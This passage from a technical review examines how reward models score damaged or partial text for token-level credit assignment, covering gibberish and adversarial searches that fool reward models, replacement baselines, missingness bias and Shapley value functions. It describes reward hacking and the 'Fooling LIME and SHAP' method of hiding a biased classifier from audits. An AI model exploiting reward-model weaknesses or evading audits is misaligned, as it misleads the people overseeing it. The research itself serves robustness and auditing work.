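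Some of the loss is legitimate, because the first half of a solution doesn't contain the answer and even a perfect judge would pick less well without it. Xu and colleagues also measured how far each score moved from its original value. Scores usually moved more when the last steps were missing than when the first steps were, and they moved most when only the final answer remained. This matters for Shapley values because a segment's value gives the score of that segment alone as much weight as the score of the complete response.

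Removing the question changed the scores least. No attribution method removes the prompt, but this result suggests that the scores depend mainly on whether a solution is internally consistent. Xu and colleagues found that a wrong question did more damage than no question in best-of-N selection, and that changing the numbers in the question changed the scores most, especially on grade-school problems. A contradiction therefore lowers scores more than missing text does. If a later sentence in the bridge response repeats the year, changing "1932" to "1930" creates a contradiction, while leaving a blank does not. The credit for "1932" could then depend heavily on whether a method replaces the year or leaves a blank. These were mathematics models trained to predict correctness, however, and reward models for conversation may behave differently.

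### Small edits and rewording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and MIT, is the broadest test for conversation. It takes pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better response, and alters them in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on the altered pairs. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The starting figures differ because each change applies only to some of the pairs.

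| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from the prompt and one from each response | 91% | 89% |
| Delete one letter in 30% of words | 91% | 88% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and the responses | 91% | 75% |
| Swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong mathematics solutions | 95% | 73% |
| Add the wrong program after the right one, and the reverse | 93% | 15% |

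Of these changes, deleting a word is the most similar to what attribution does, and it did little harm. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 4. That is encouraging for P2T, which estimates the effect of replacing one token at a time, and for any of Koo and colleagues' masked texts that lack only a word or two. But the benchmark used only deletions that kept the meaning close to the original, according to an automatic measure of similarity, and the deletions that matter most to attribution change the meaning. Calculating Shapley values also involves comparing much more heavily damaged texts, with about half the segments missing on average, because the formula gives each size of coalition the same total weight.

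Paraphrasing did far more harm than deleting a word, so even a fluent, complete text can get an unreliable score. In the last row of the table, the added program comes after the first program has returned its result, so it never runs. Yet the reward model went from nearly always preferring the right program to nearly always preferring the wrong one. It may have scored the programs mainly by what came last, which would fit the finding of Xu and colleagues that the last steps matter most. If so, removing the final segment of a response changes the score partly because another segment is now last, and some of that segment's influence will be credited to the one removed.

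Accuracy also misses score changes that don't alter the rankings. Wu and colleagues report that some changes barely affected the rankings but moved the scores by large amounts. If a change takes 2 points off both responses in a pair, their ranking stays the same. Attribution has no second response to compare with, so it would count the 2 points as the value of the missing words.

Adding a sentence to a complete response tests this kind of subtraction more directly. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) inserted random sentences from web pages and Wikipedia into responses that labelers had preferred. The change in score is the inserted sentence's contribution, which should be zero or negative if the sentence is irrelevant. With a reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, the score rose in only 2.33% of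 cases.

This reward model almost always got the sign right for sentences that plainly did not belong. But the test only compared a complete response with the same response plus one extra sentence, whereas most of a SCAR credit comes from comparisons between partial texts. The test also used prompts on which every reward model in the study already ranked the responses correctly, so the figure is probably better than it would be on harder prompts.

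### Meaningless text

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested whether a reward model could score nonsense above a good answer. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. On 100 prompts, answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.48 on average. Two kinds of gibberish, found by searching for high-scoring text, averaged 33.64 and 43.78. The texts consisted of repeated fragments, code-like strings and words from several languages. All 800 texts in the higher-scoring set scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

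A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, had the same weakness. It gave GPT-5 answers an average score of 8.12 and the two kinds of gibberish average scores of 16.86 and 14.81. A top result on a benchmark of ordinary responses therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will score other kinds of text sensibly.

The high scores for meaningless text depended on particular patterns that were found only by searching. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42 on the Llama-based model, and none scored higher than the GPT-5 answer. On the Qwen-based model they averaged −7.94, and 1% scored higher than the GPT-5 answer.

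Zhang and colleagues also cut one set of their texts short at intervals of 256 tokens. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and the average stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A method that rewards changes between prefix scores would give the last eighth of the text more than 20 points, although it was no more meaningful than the rest. But the result also suggests that the danger is limited, because parts of a meaningless text with a high score don't necessarily score high themselves, so deleting some of the text may bring the score back down.

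### Searched-for failures and ordinary deletions

Both studies tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. One used a search that kept whatever text scored highest, and the model gave the resulting gibberish more than twice the average score of GPT-5's answers. When Tamber and colleagues instead inserted randomly sampled sentences into good responses, the score rose only 2.01% of the time.

Tamber and colleagues also measured how much searching it takes to make a rejected response outscore the preferred one. They changed letters and words step by step, testing 256 versions at each step and carrying the best forward. Against their own 3-billion-parameter reward model, simple changes to spelling and word order succeeded in 93% of cases within 512 steps. They took 98 steps on average, or about 25,000 scored texts per success. Word swaps suggested by a language model, which produce more readable text,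 succeeded in 99% of cases and took 49 steps on average. Larger reward models were not reliably harder to mislead. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the 3-billion-parameter version was harder to mislead than both the 1-billion and the 8-billion versions.

Attribution scores a fixed set of altered texts for each response and averages all the differences, without searching for texts that score well. The gibberish results show that reward models make extreme errors on unusual text, but not how often a deletion will cause one. The low scores for random tokens suggest that it rarely will.

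Attribution can go wrong without an extreme error. In the bridge example, overrating a pleasantry by 3 points gave it as much credit as the fact. Errors of that size could be common without showing up in these tests, because none of them scored the kind of text SCAR typically produces, which has several good sentences with blanks between them. One-word deletions and inserted sentences leave a response almost whole, while random tokens are far more damaged than anything SCAR produces. The policy also chooses the segments, so training could reintroduce a search if it favored segments whose fragments happen to score well.

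### Training reward models on altered text

Developers can try to fix the reward model instead of the attribution method. Tamber and colleagues did this with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered texts to the training data. For a response y and an altered version y′, they added a penalty of the form

w × max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

where w sets its strength. The penalty is zero unless the altered version scores higher than the original. The alterations included spelling changes, token swaps and inserted sentences. A combined version of the training also applied small shifts to the numbers that represent each token inside the model.

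Combined training reduced how often inserted sentences raised the score, from 2.33% to 0.03%. It also cut the success rate of searches that changed spelling and word order from 93% to 63%, and raised the average number of steps they needed from 98 to 276. But the language-model word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, though they took 83 steps instead of 49. Training on one kind of alteration protected unevenly against others, so a model trained on token swaps and inserted sentences might not handle blanks well.

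Adversarial training changed ordinary accuracy only slightly. Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9% for the 3-billion-parameter reward model and rose from 66.9% to 67.8% for an 8-billion one. The researchers then trained policies against the 8-billion models, giving one reward per complete response. An AI judge preferred the policy from the adversarially trained model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one from the ordinary model in 39.9%; the rest were ties. With a weaker KL penalty, the gap narrowed to 46.3% against 42.6%. The policies from the adversarially trained models also tended to stay closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

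For attribution, this penalty has a drawback when the alteration is a deletion. Suppose the bridge response includes the false sentence "It is in Melbourne." Deleting that sentence should raise the score, and that rise gives the sentence negative credit. Penalizing any altered text that outscores the original would train the reward model not to raise the score. The spelling and word-order changes used in training do include deleting words, but only one small change at a time. Extending the penalty to deletions of whole sentences would make it harder for attribution to give bad sentences negative credit.

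Wu and colleagues took a different approach, training a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their loss for a response with a human rating s is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where ỹ is the paraphrase and α is 10 in the main experiments. The training used only paraphrases, but it also helped with the other changes in the benchmark. On ordinary conversations, those other changes had cost a standard reward model 15.9 points of accuracy. They cost the new one 8.3. On coding and mathematics, the loss shrank from 21.9 points to 16.6.

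The tradeoff was lower accuracy on unaltered text, which fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on ordinary conversations and from 84.6% to 78.9% on safety questions. The new model was also less accurate than the standard one on the altered safety questions, at 73.1% against 75.3%, so its smaller drop there came entirely from its lower accuracy on the unaltered versions. Still, when the researchers used the two models to choose among 64 responses or to select training data for a policy, an AI judge preferred the new model's results, in up to 59% of cases.

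Tamber and colleagues also tried paraphrase training, but it gave little protection, so they left it out of their combined method. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, because Wu and colleagues tested fixed changes chosen without regard to the reward model's scores, while Tamber and colleagues searched for the changes that worked best against each model. Attribution's deletions are closer to the fixed changes, but they have no obvious target score for training. A paraphrase can be trained to match the original's score, whereas training the reward model to ignore a deleted sentence would erase the difference that attribution is meant to measure.

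When a response stops early, the policy can finish it several times. The average score of the finished versions estimates the value of the unfinished one, so it is a workable target. In earlier work, Mudgal and colleagues trained a separate scorer for unfinished responses, and Quamar and colleagues count the extra training as a drawback. Such a scorer would suit RED and the OSPO runs that start with the first segment. It would not be enough for SCAR, whose texts have gaps in the middle. A target for those texts would require a model that can write missing sentences to fit what comes before and after.

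## What to put in place of removed text

A Shapley value compares what a group earns with and without a given player. In game theory the player can be left out, but a reward model can only score a sequence of tokens. A method that removes a sentence must therefore close the gap or fill it, and the reward model scores the resulting text, including the new join or the filler.

No filler is inherently neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If zero stands for a missing measurement, the model may treat the patient as gravely ill, because it has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a stand-in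 has to be a possible input, so a model can't distinguish it from a real value. The same can happen with text when, for example, a user asks for a fill-in-the-blank quiz and blanks belong in the answer. A method that replaces text with blanks would give no credit to a segment made up only of blanks, because replacing it changes nothing.

### The fixed options

The table lists the main ways to represent missing text without writing something new, and what each might signal to a reward model.

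| Replacement | What it may signal besides missing content |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with the gap closed (OSPO) | A shorter response with abrupt jumps |
| Blank spaces (SCAR) | An unfinished draft, a form to fill in or careless formatting |
| A mask token | A missing word, if the model learned that meaning in training |
| A padding token (P2T) | The end of a document in some models, nothing definite in others |
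| An end-of-sequence token | A finished response, even when more text follows |
| A vector of zeros | An input that no real token produces |
| The average of all token embeddings | An input that no real token produces |
| The original tokens, hidden from the model's attention | A jump in position between the words on either side |

Deleting a sentence shortens the text. If a reward model favors long answers, the deletion lowers the score whatever the sentence contains, and long sentences receive more credit because of their length alone. Blanks, mask tokens and padding can preserve the length, but they interrupt the writing, and a reward model that favors fluent text may lower the score for that reason.

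Researchers disagree about whether a mask token can stand in for removed text. BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained to fill in words that a mask token had replaced, so it learned to treat the token as a missing word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also applies a mask token to newer language models, and argues that it cancels a word's meaning without making the input unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of models that predict the next token. These models have no trained mask token, and the paper describes zero vectors and padding as states that such a model "never learned to read as an absence of information". The second view fits reward models better, because developers usually build them from next-token models and then train them on complete responses. Nothing in that training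 would teach a reward model that a particular token marks removed text.

The end-of-sequence token has the opposite problem, because it does have a meaning. Koo and colleagues note that the final token usually represents the quality of the whole response. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this token's embedding in place of removed text, but it measures how prompt tokens affect the probability that a language model gives to a fixed response. A false ending may do less harm there, because the model isn't being used to score whether the response is complete.

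### The debate over baselines

The attribution literature calls the input that stands for "nothing there" the baseline. Much of the debate about it started with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the slope of the model's output F along the way:

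credit of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i between x′ and x)

The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′) for every baseline, so a correct total is not evidence that the baseline is good.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and carries no signal. The second condition is needed because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. Credits measured against that picture would partly reflect the microscope. For text, they recommend a vector of zeros. They concede that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of zeros represents a completely unimportant word.

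The first condition doesn't carry over to reward models, because their zero point, unlike a classifier's, is arbitrary.

Averaging the slope also reduces P2T's extrapolation error. If the output levels off before the real input, P2T gives no credit, while integrated gradients counts the earlier rise. However, integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, while P2T needs one. The points along the line are not real tokens either, so the method replaces one kind of unusual input with many. Shapley values similarly use mixtures of the real input and the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that some of these mixtures would be very different from the training data and would distort the credits.

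Sturmfels and colleagues tested several baselines for integrated gradients on an image classifier. With a black baseline, black pixels never get credit, even if the object in the picture is black. They tried blurred pictures, random noise and pictures from the training data instead, then removed the pixels with the most credit from 1,000 images and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training pictures and uniform noise did well. But the test also has to fill in the removed pixels, and the blurred baseline did particularly well when they were filled in by blurring. They did not name a best baseline.

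Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, extended the debate to text. They imagine training BERT to label single words as positive or negative. Replacing any word with a mask token produces the same input, so every word's importance depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings rather than on what the model learned about sentiment. A reward model's score for a fully blanked response has the same weakness.

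A more familiar objection to replacing tokens is that nobody can tell whether a score fell because information disappeared or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak, arguing that for a given trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the output to change. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to explain the model. But credits used as rewards need to reflect the quality of the text, and a reward model's reaction to blanks may have nothing to do with quality.

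Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, then compared several ways of removing the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Since the missing information was the same each time, any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. The two best methods were hiding tokens from the model's attention and replacing them with a mask token. Accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token, and up to 4.72 points lower when tokens were deleted than when they were hidden. The mask token's result probably depends on BERT-style training, but hiding tokens doesn't require the model to have learned a special symbol.

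Training on text with tokens removed helped more than any choice of replacement. For each training example, the researchers added a copy that had the same label but was missing at least half of its tokens. Accuracy on text with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

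The extra training also reduced the effects that a search could find. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a random search for the tokens whose removal would most reduce confidence lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 56 points on average, but the retrained model's by only 32. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. The same could apply to rewards based on damaged text, if training the policy amounts to a search.

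This training doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because removing text is more likely to change a preference than a class label. A film review may still be positive with half its words removed, but deleting the key sentence from the better of two answers can make it the worse one.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for the systematic errors that a replacement causes. They blacked out square patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its predictions shifted toward classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", apparently in response to the pattern of black squares.

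The researchers measured the bias in three ways. They calculated the entropy of the predictions, which falls when the predictions are concentrated in a few classes. They counted how often removing patches changed a prediction, including patches that mattered little. When a prediction changed, they checked how close the new class was to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When a quarter of the picture was blacked out, ResNet-50's new predictions had little to do with the original ones.

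This made attribution unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, one of the tools Koo and colleagues use, with eight replacement colors. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked highest under different colors agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions changed the predictions about as often as blacking out random ones.

A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, largely avoided the bias when the researchers dropped patches instead of blacking them out. Dropping a patch leaves the recorded positions of the others unchanged. The researchers remark that words are easy to remove from sentences, but deleting a word moves every later word forward. For text, the closest equivalent to dropping patches is hiding tokens from attention, which did better than deletion in Hase and colleagues' tests.

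Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a single number for the bias. It is the KL divergence between the share of each class in a model's predictions on damaged inputs and its share on intact inputs. Suppose a model calls half of all intact brain scans healthy, but 90% of the damaged ones. The bias is then

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

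The measure is zero when the shares match, so it can miss errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans switching places.

### When a penalty for blanks cancels

A bias in the scores doesn't always change the credits. In the three-sentence bridge response, A gives the opening date, B mentions trains and cars, and C is the pleasantry. In the first case, suppose the reward model takes off 1 point for each blank. In the second case, suppose C is a long, rambling pleasantry that leaves a long blank, so the reward model takes off 4 points for that blank but still 1 point for a blank in place of A or B. The credits below are exact Shapley values with v(empty) fixed at 0, as in SCAR.

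| Sentences kept | No penalty | 1 point per blank | 4 points for C's blank, 1 for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| A and B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A and C | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Credits of A, B and C** | **3.5, 1.0, 0.5** | **3.5, 1.0, 0.5** | **2.5, 0, 2.5** |

The equal penalty for each blank cancels out. A sentence added second or third fills a blank and gains 1 point, while a sentence added first leaves two blanks and loses 2 points compared with the fixed zero. Each sentence comes first in a third of the orders, so the gains and losses balance. The same is true of any penalty that depends only on the number of blanks. If the method instead measures v(empty) on the fully blanked text, every credit rises by 1 point, which also changes the total reward.

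Unequal penalties don't cancel, because each segment's credit changes by its own penalty minus the average penalty. The pleasantry gains 2 points and the other sentences lose 1 each, which leaves the pleasantry with as much credit as the date. SCAR fills the position of every missing token, so longer segments leave longer blanks, but it is an open question whether reward models penalize longer blanks more. The credits would be the same if the reward model took 3 points off any text missing its last sentence because the text looked unfinished.

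Position bias can also come from the model or the attribution method, so a better replacement would not necessarily remove it. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random sequences of words or punctuation with random labels, so that no position carried any information. SHAP, LIME and gradient methods still consistently gave the most credit to certain positions. In BERT, this bias appeared mostly toward the end of the sequence.

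Because SCAR uses Owen values, an equal penalty for each blank cancels only if every group has the same number of segments. If A and B are in one group and C is alone in another, a penalty of 1 point per blank lowers C's value by 0.5 points and raises A's and B's by 0.25 each.

An equal penalty for every masked token affects other methods differently. Koo and colleagues convert credits into shares with a softmax, which gives the same shares when every credit rises by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change them. P2T divides each token's influence by the total, so the penalty makes the shares more equal. In the earlier five-token example, "1932" had 60% of the influence. If padding lowered the score by an extra 0.2 at every position, and the gradient captured this, the share for "1932" would fall to about 38%.

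### Correcting the scores afterward

Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that adjusts the model's outputs and leaves the model itself unchanged. A classifier produces a list of raw scores z, one for each class. MCal replaces z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. It learns W and b from pairs of intact and damaged inputs, and trains the corrected output for the damaged input to match the class the model chose for the intact one. This fitting problem is convex, so standard training methods can find the best solution. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, the researchers recommend a separate correction for each level of damage.

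MCal was tested on medical images, tables of patient data and medical exam questions. The exam questions were given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". On one of the image datasets, MCal reduced missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.009. It often did better than retraining the model and did not reduce accuracy, but using a single correction for all levels of damage usually did worse than retraining. MCal needs access to raw scores, can overfit when there are many classes, and may not be enough for some kinds of model.

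It would be attractive to correct a reward model in this way, since that would not require training it again. But a reward model has only one output, so W and b shrink to two numbers for each level of damage:

corrected score = a × score + b

If the level of damage is the number of missing segments, b adds the same amount to every text with the same number of blanks. The example above shows that exact Shapley values already cancel such a shift when v(empty) is fixed. a can only stretch or compress the scores. Neither number can correct a penalty that depends on which segment is missing. In the last column of the table, A alone and C alone both score −2, so the correction would give them the same score, although they would score 3 and 0 without the penalty.

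MCal's fitting target is another obstacle, because it pushes the output for damaged inputs toward the output for intact ones. This would erase the differences that attribution is meant to measure, as would training a reward model to ignore deletions. Fragments have no agreed correct score to use as the target instead.

### P2T's comparison of replacements

Wu and colleagues, who developed P2T, compared four replacements by training a Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy with each, using step scores from ReasonFlux-PRM-7B. The table gives each policy's average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

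| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0% |
| Step scores added, with no redistribution within steps | 50.6% |
| Redistribution with the end-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| Redistribution with a zero vector | 51.4% |
| Redistribution with the mean embedding | 52.5% |
| Redistribution with the padding token | 53.8% |

Dividing the reward within each step added 3.2 points when the padding token replaced the removed text, but gave no benefit with the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of a message. The choice of replacement therefore made as much difference as using token-level rewards.

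Wu and colleagues think the best replacement is one unrelated to what the reward model evaluates. Qwen models also use the padding token to separate documents during early training, so the reward model has been trained on it, but it almost never appears inside a solution. The end-of-turn token is closely tied to completing a response, so inserting it adds a signal about what the reward model evaluates. Zero vectors and the mean embedding add no such signal, but they are artificial inputs, which the researchers suggest may make P2T's estimates less reliable.

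The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. P2T estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient at the real text, so the reward model never scored a text that contained one. With a zero vector, the estimate reduces to the gradient multiplied by the token's embedding. The comparison therefore measures how useful the four estimates were in training. It can't show how a reward model would score a response full of padding, which anyone using a method like SCAR would need to know.

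The gaps are also small, and they come from one policy and one reward model. The padding token scored 1.3 points higher than the mean embedding, and the end-of-turn token scored 0.3 points lower than no redistribution. The paper gives a single figure for each replacement, with no spread across repeated training runs. For comparison, switching between three reward models changed P2T's accuracy by up to 3.8 points.

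The ranking may also depend on details of the Qwen models. A padding token that a model always ignored in training would have no learned meaning, so it could behave more like an artificial vector. Some developers pad with the end-of-sequence token. If that token also ends each message, P2T's best and worst options would be the same token.

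## Replacing removed text with likely text

A blank or a padding token looks the same whatever sentence it replaces. An alternative is to fill each gap with ordinary text and average the model's output over many replacements. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether the replacement should fit the parts that remain. The model may have to score inputs unlike anything in its training data if the replacement doesn't fit, but a part that had no effect on the output can receive credit if it does. Most of this research concerns tabular data and images, but both problems also arise with text.

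### Two value functions

Let f be the model, x_S the features that stay in a coalition S, and x_R the features that the method removes. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, compare two definitions of the coalition's value:

off-manifold: v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_R)], where x′_R ~ p(x_R)

on-manifold: v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_R)], where x′_R ~ p(x_R | x_S)

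E stands for an average, and p is the distribution of the data. The off-manifold version fills in the missing values from randomly chosen data points, regardless of the kept values. The on-manifold version uses only data points that match the kept values.

Suppose a model uses people's height and weight, and the method keeps a height of 190 cm. The off-manifold version might pair it with a small child's weight of 20 kg, which describes a person who doesn't exist. The on-manifold version uses the weights of people who are 190 cm tall. A fixed replacement, such as SCAR's blanks, is an off-manifold value function with only one possible replacement.

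### The case for fillings that fit

Frye and colleagues argue that a model's output on impossible inputs is uncontrolled, so credits based on it can be wrong. They tested this on synthetic data. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five readings reflected the opposite value. A detector learned to find these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest credits to the first five features. Off-manifold credits failed this test for about a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. On-manifold credits failed far less often. The off-manifold method did worse because it mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, which created new outliers.

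Sentences taken from different responses can contradict each other in the same way. For example, one may give the opening year as 1930 and a later one may say 1932. Xu and colleagues found that contradictions lowered reward models' scores more than missing text did.

On-manifold values are harder to compute, because few data points match a given set of kept values exactly. Frye and colleagues offer two solutions. One is a generative model, a variational autoencoder, which learns to produce plausible values for the missing features from the kept ones. The other is a surrogate model g, which receives only the kept features and learns to predict the original model's output on the complete input by minimizing

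E[(f(x) − g(x_S))²]

over many data points and coalitions. The surrogate can't know the missing features, so its best prediction is the average output over everything they might be, which is the on-manifold value.

The surrogate did better on all four datasets. On images of handwritten digits, its squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for off-manifold fillings. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative method. However, each new model needs its own surrogate, while one generative model works for any number of models trained on the same data.

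In another experiment, Frye and colleagues used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether people had used LSD. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers. The average gain in accuracy from adding an answer closely matched its on-manifold credit in a single fixed model. On-manifold credits therefore reflect how informative a feature is about the outcome, which may differ from how much the model uses it.

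### Hiding a bias off the manifold

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately exploited the gap between real and altered inputs. They started with classifiers that made decisions purely on race or gender. They then trained a detector to distinguish real data from the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP create, and combined the two:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

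Here f is the biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one that uses an unrelated feature. The combined classifier discriminates against real people but gives harmless outputs when an attribution tool tests it.

The experiments used data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. With LIME, the harmless feature ranked first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. Against SHAP, the attack displaced the sensitive feature from first place in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases. It was less effective when ψ used two unrelated features, succeeding in 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets tested. Using zeros as SHAP's replacement values made the attack stronger.

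The classifiers built to fool LIME always gave the same predictions as the biased originals on real test data, but those built to fool SHAP did so only 75% to 91% of the time, presumably because the detector misclassified some real cases as altered.

The experiment shows that these attributions can be arbitrarily wrong even when a model behaves well on ordinary data. A reward model could pass every test on complete responses while its scores for fragments produced meaningless credits. But Slack and colleagues controlled the model and designed it to fail this way. In reward-model training, nobody is trying to hide the model's behavior, and the policy can change only the text, not the reward model. The experiment doesn't measure how often such errors arise by accident, or whether a policy would find them.

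Frye and colleagues repeated the idea with a network that predicted income from census data. They then trained it further to stop using sex directly, which left its predictions unchanged for 98.5% of people. The off-manifold credit for sex fell to zero, but the on-manifold credit barely changed because other features still revealed a person's sex. This gives on-manifold credit an advantage in auditing for discrimination.

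### Credit for features that the model never uses

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the same property is a mistake. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, so in their view one should measure an input's effect by setting its value directly and letting the other inputs vary as they normally would. Observing that the input has that value would also give information about the other inputs. They therefore think the off-manifold definition is correct and that replacing it with the on-manifold one makes Shapley values worse.

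Their argument rests on a small example. Suppose f(x1, x2) = x1, so the model ignores x2. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with even odds. The credits for the input (1, 1) are:

| | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither kept) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(x1 kept) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2 kept) | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(both kept) | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit of x1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Credit of x2** | **0** | **0.25** |

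The two columns differ only when the method keeps x2 and fills in x1. The off-manifold version sets x1 to 0 half the time, regardless of x2. The on-manifold version sets x1 to 1 because x1 is always 1 when x2 is 1, so x2 gets half the credit for a result it didn't affect.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a model that predicted the progress of diabetes. The model used three of the ten measurements, but the on-manifold method also gave credit to the other seven. They also pointed out a problem that arises when every value in an input is unique in the data. The only data point that matches any kept value is then the input itself, so each nonempty coalition has the same value as the complete input. All features therefore receive equal credit, whatever the model does with them. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes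 measurements was enough to cause this.

Some researchers reject both sides. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic setup doesn't fit the questions explanations are meant to answer, and advises against using it outside narrow settings. *cc-Shapley* (2026) continues the causal side of the dispute, arguing that measuring feature importance requires causal context.

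In the two-feature example, no method can satisfy both sides. The models f = x1 and f = x2 give identical outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that occur, and differ only on (0, 1) and (1, 0). A method that ignores the models' outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0) must give both models the same credits, and a method that uses those outputs is open to the attack by Slack and colleagues.

### Two compromises

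Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep a fixed replacement x′ but multiply the model's output by the probability density of the altered input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

An input that rarely occurs then has little effect on the credits. They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms covering both the model and the data. One axiom, robustness, requires that if two models f₁ and f₂ satisfy |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × p(x) ≤ ε for every input, their values for any coalition differ by at most a constant times ε. For this value function, the constant is 1.

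On-manifold values don't have this guarantee. They depend on the density of the complete input divided by the density of the kept features, and if the kept features are a rare combination, every way of filling in the rest produces a rare input. Yeh and colleagues demonstrated this on census data. They altered a biased network off the manifold while preserving more than 99% of its predictions. The off-manifold credit for sex turned negative, the on-manifold credit fell by more than half, and the credit from their own method fell only slightly.

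The drawback is that the credits now add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), so they no longer divide up the model's output. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that the method therefore explains the wrong function. In their example, x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed, and f = exp(x1²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so x1 gets no credit even though it is the only variable the model uses.

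Reward models have another problem because their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose an ordinary text scores −1 and a strange text, which is a hundred times less likely, scores −3. Weighting the scores by likelihood, with weights of 1 and 0.01, changes them to −1 and −0.03, so the strange text looks better.

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which makes off-manifold fillings and averages only over those that fall in a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

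v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_R) | (x_S, x′_R) is in Z], where x′_R ~ p(x_R)

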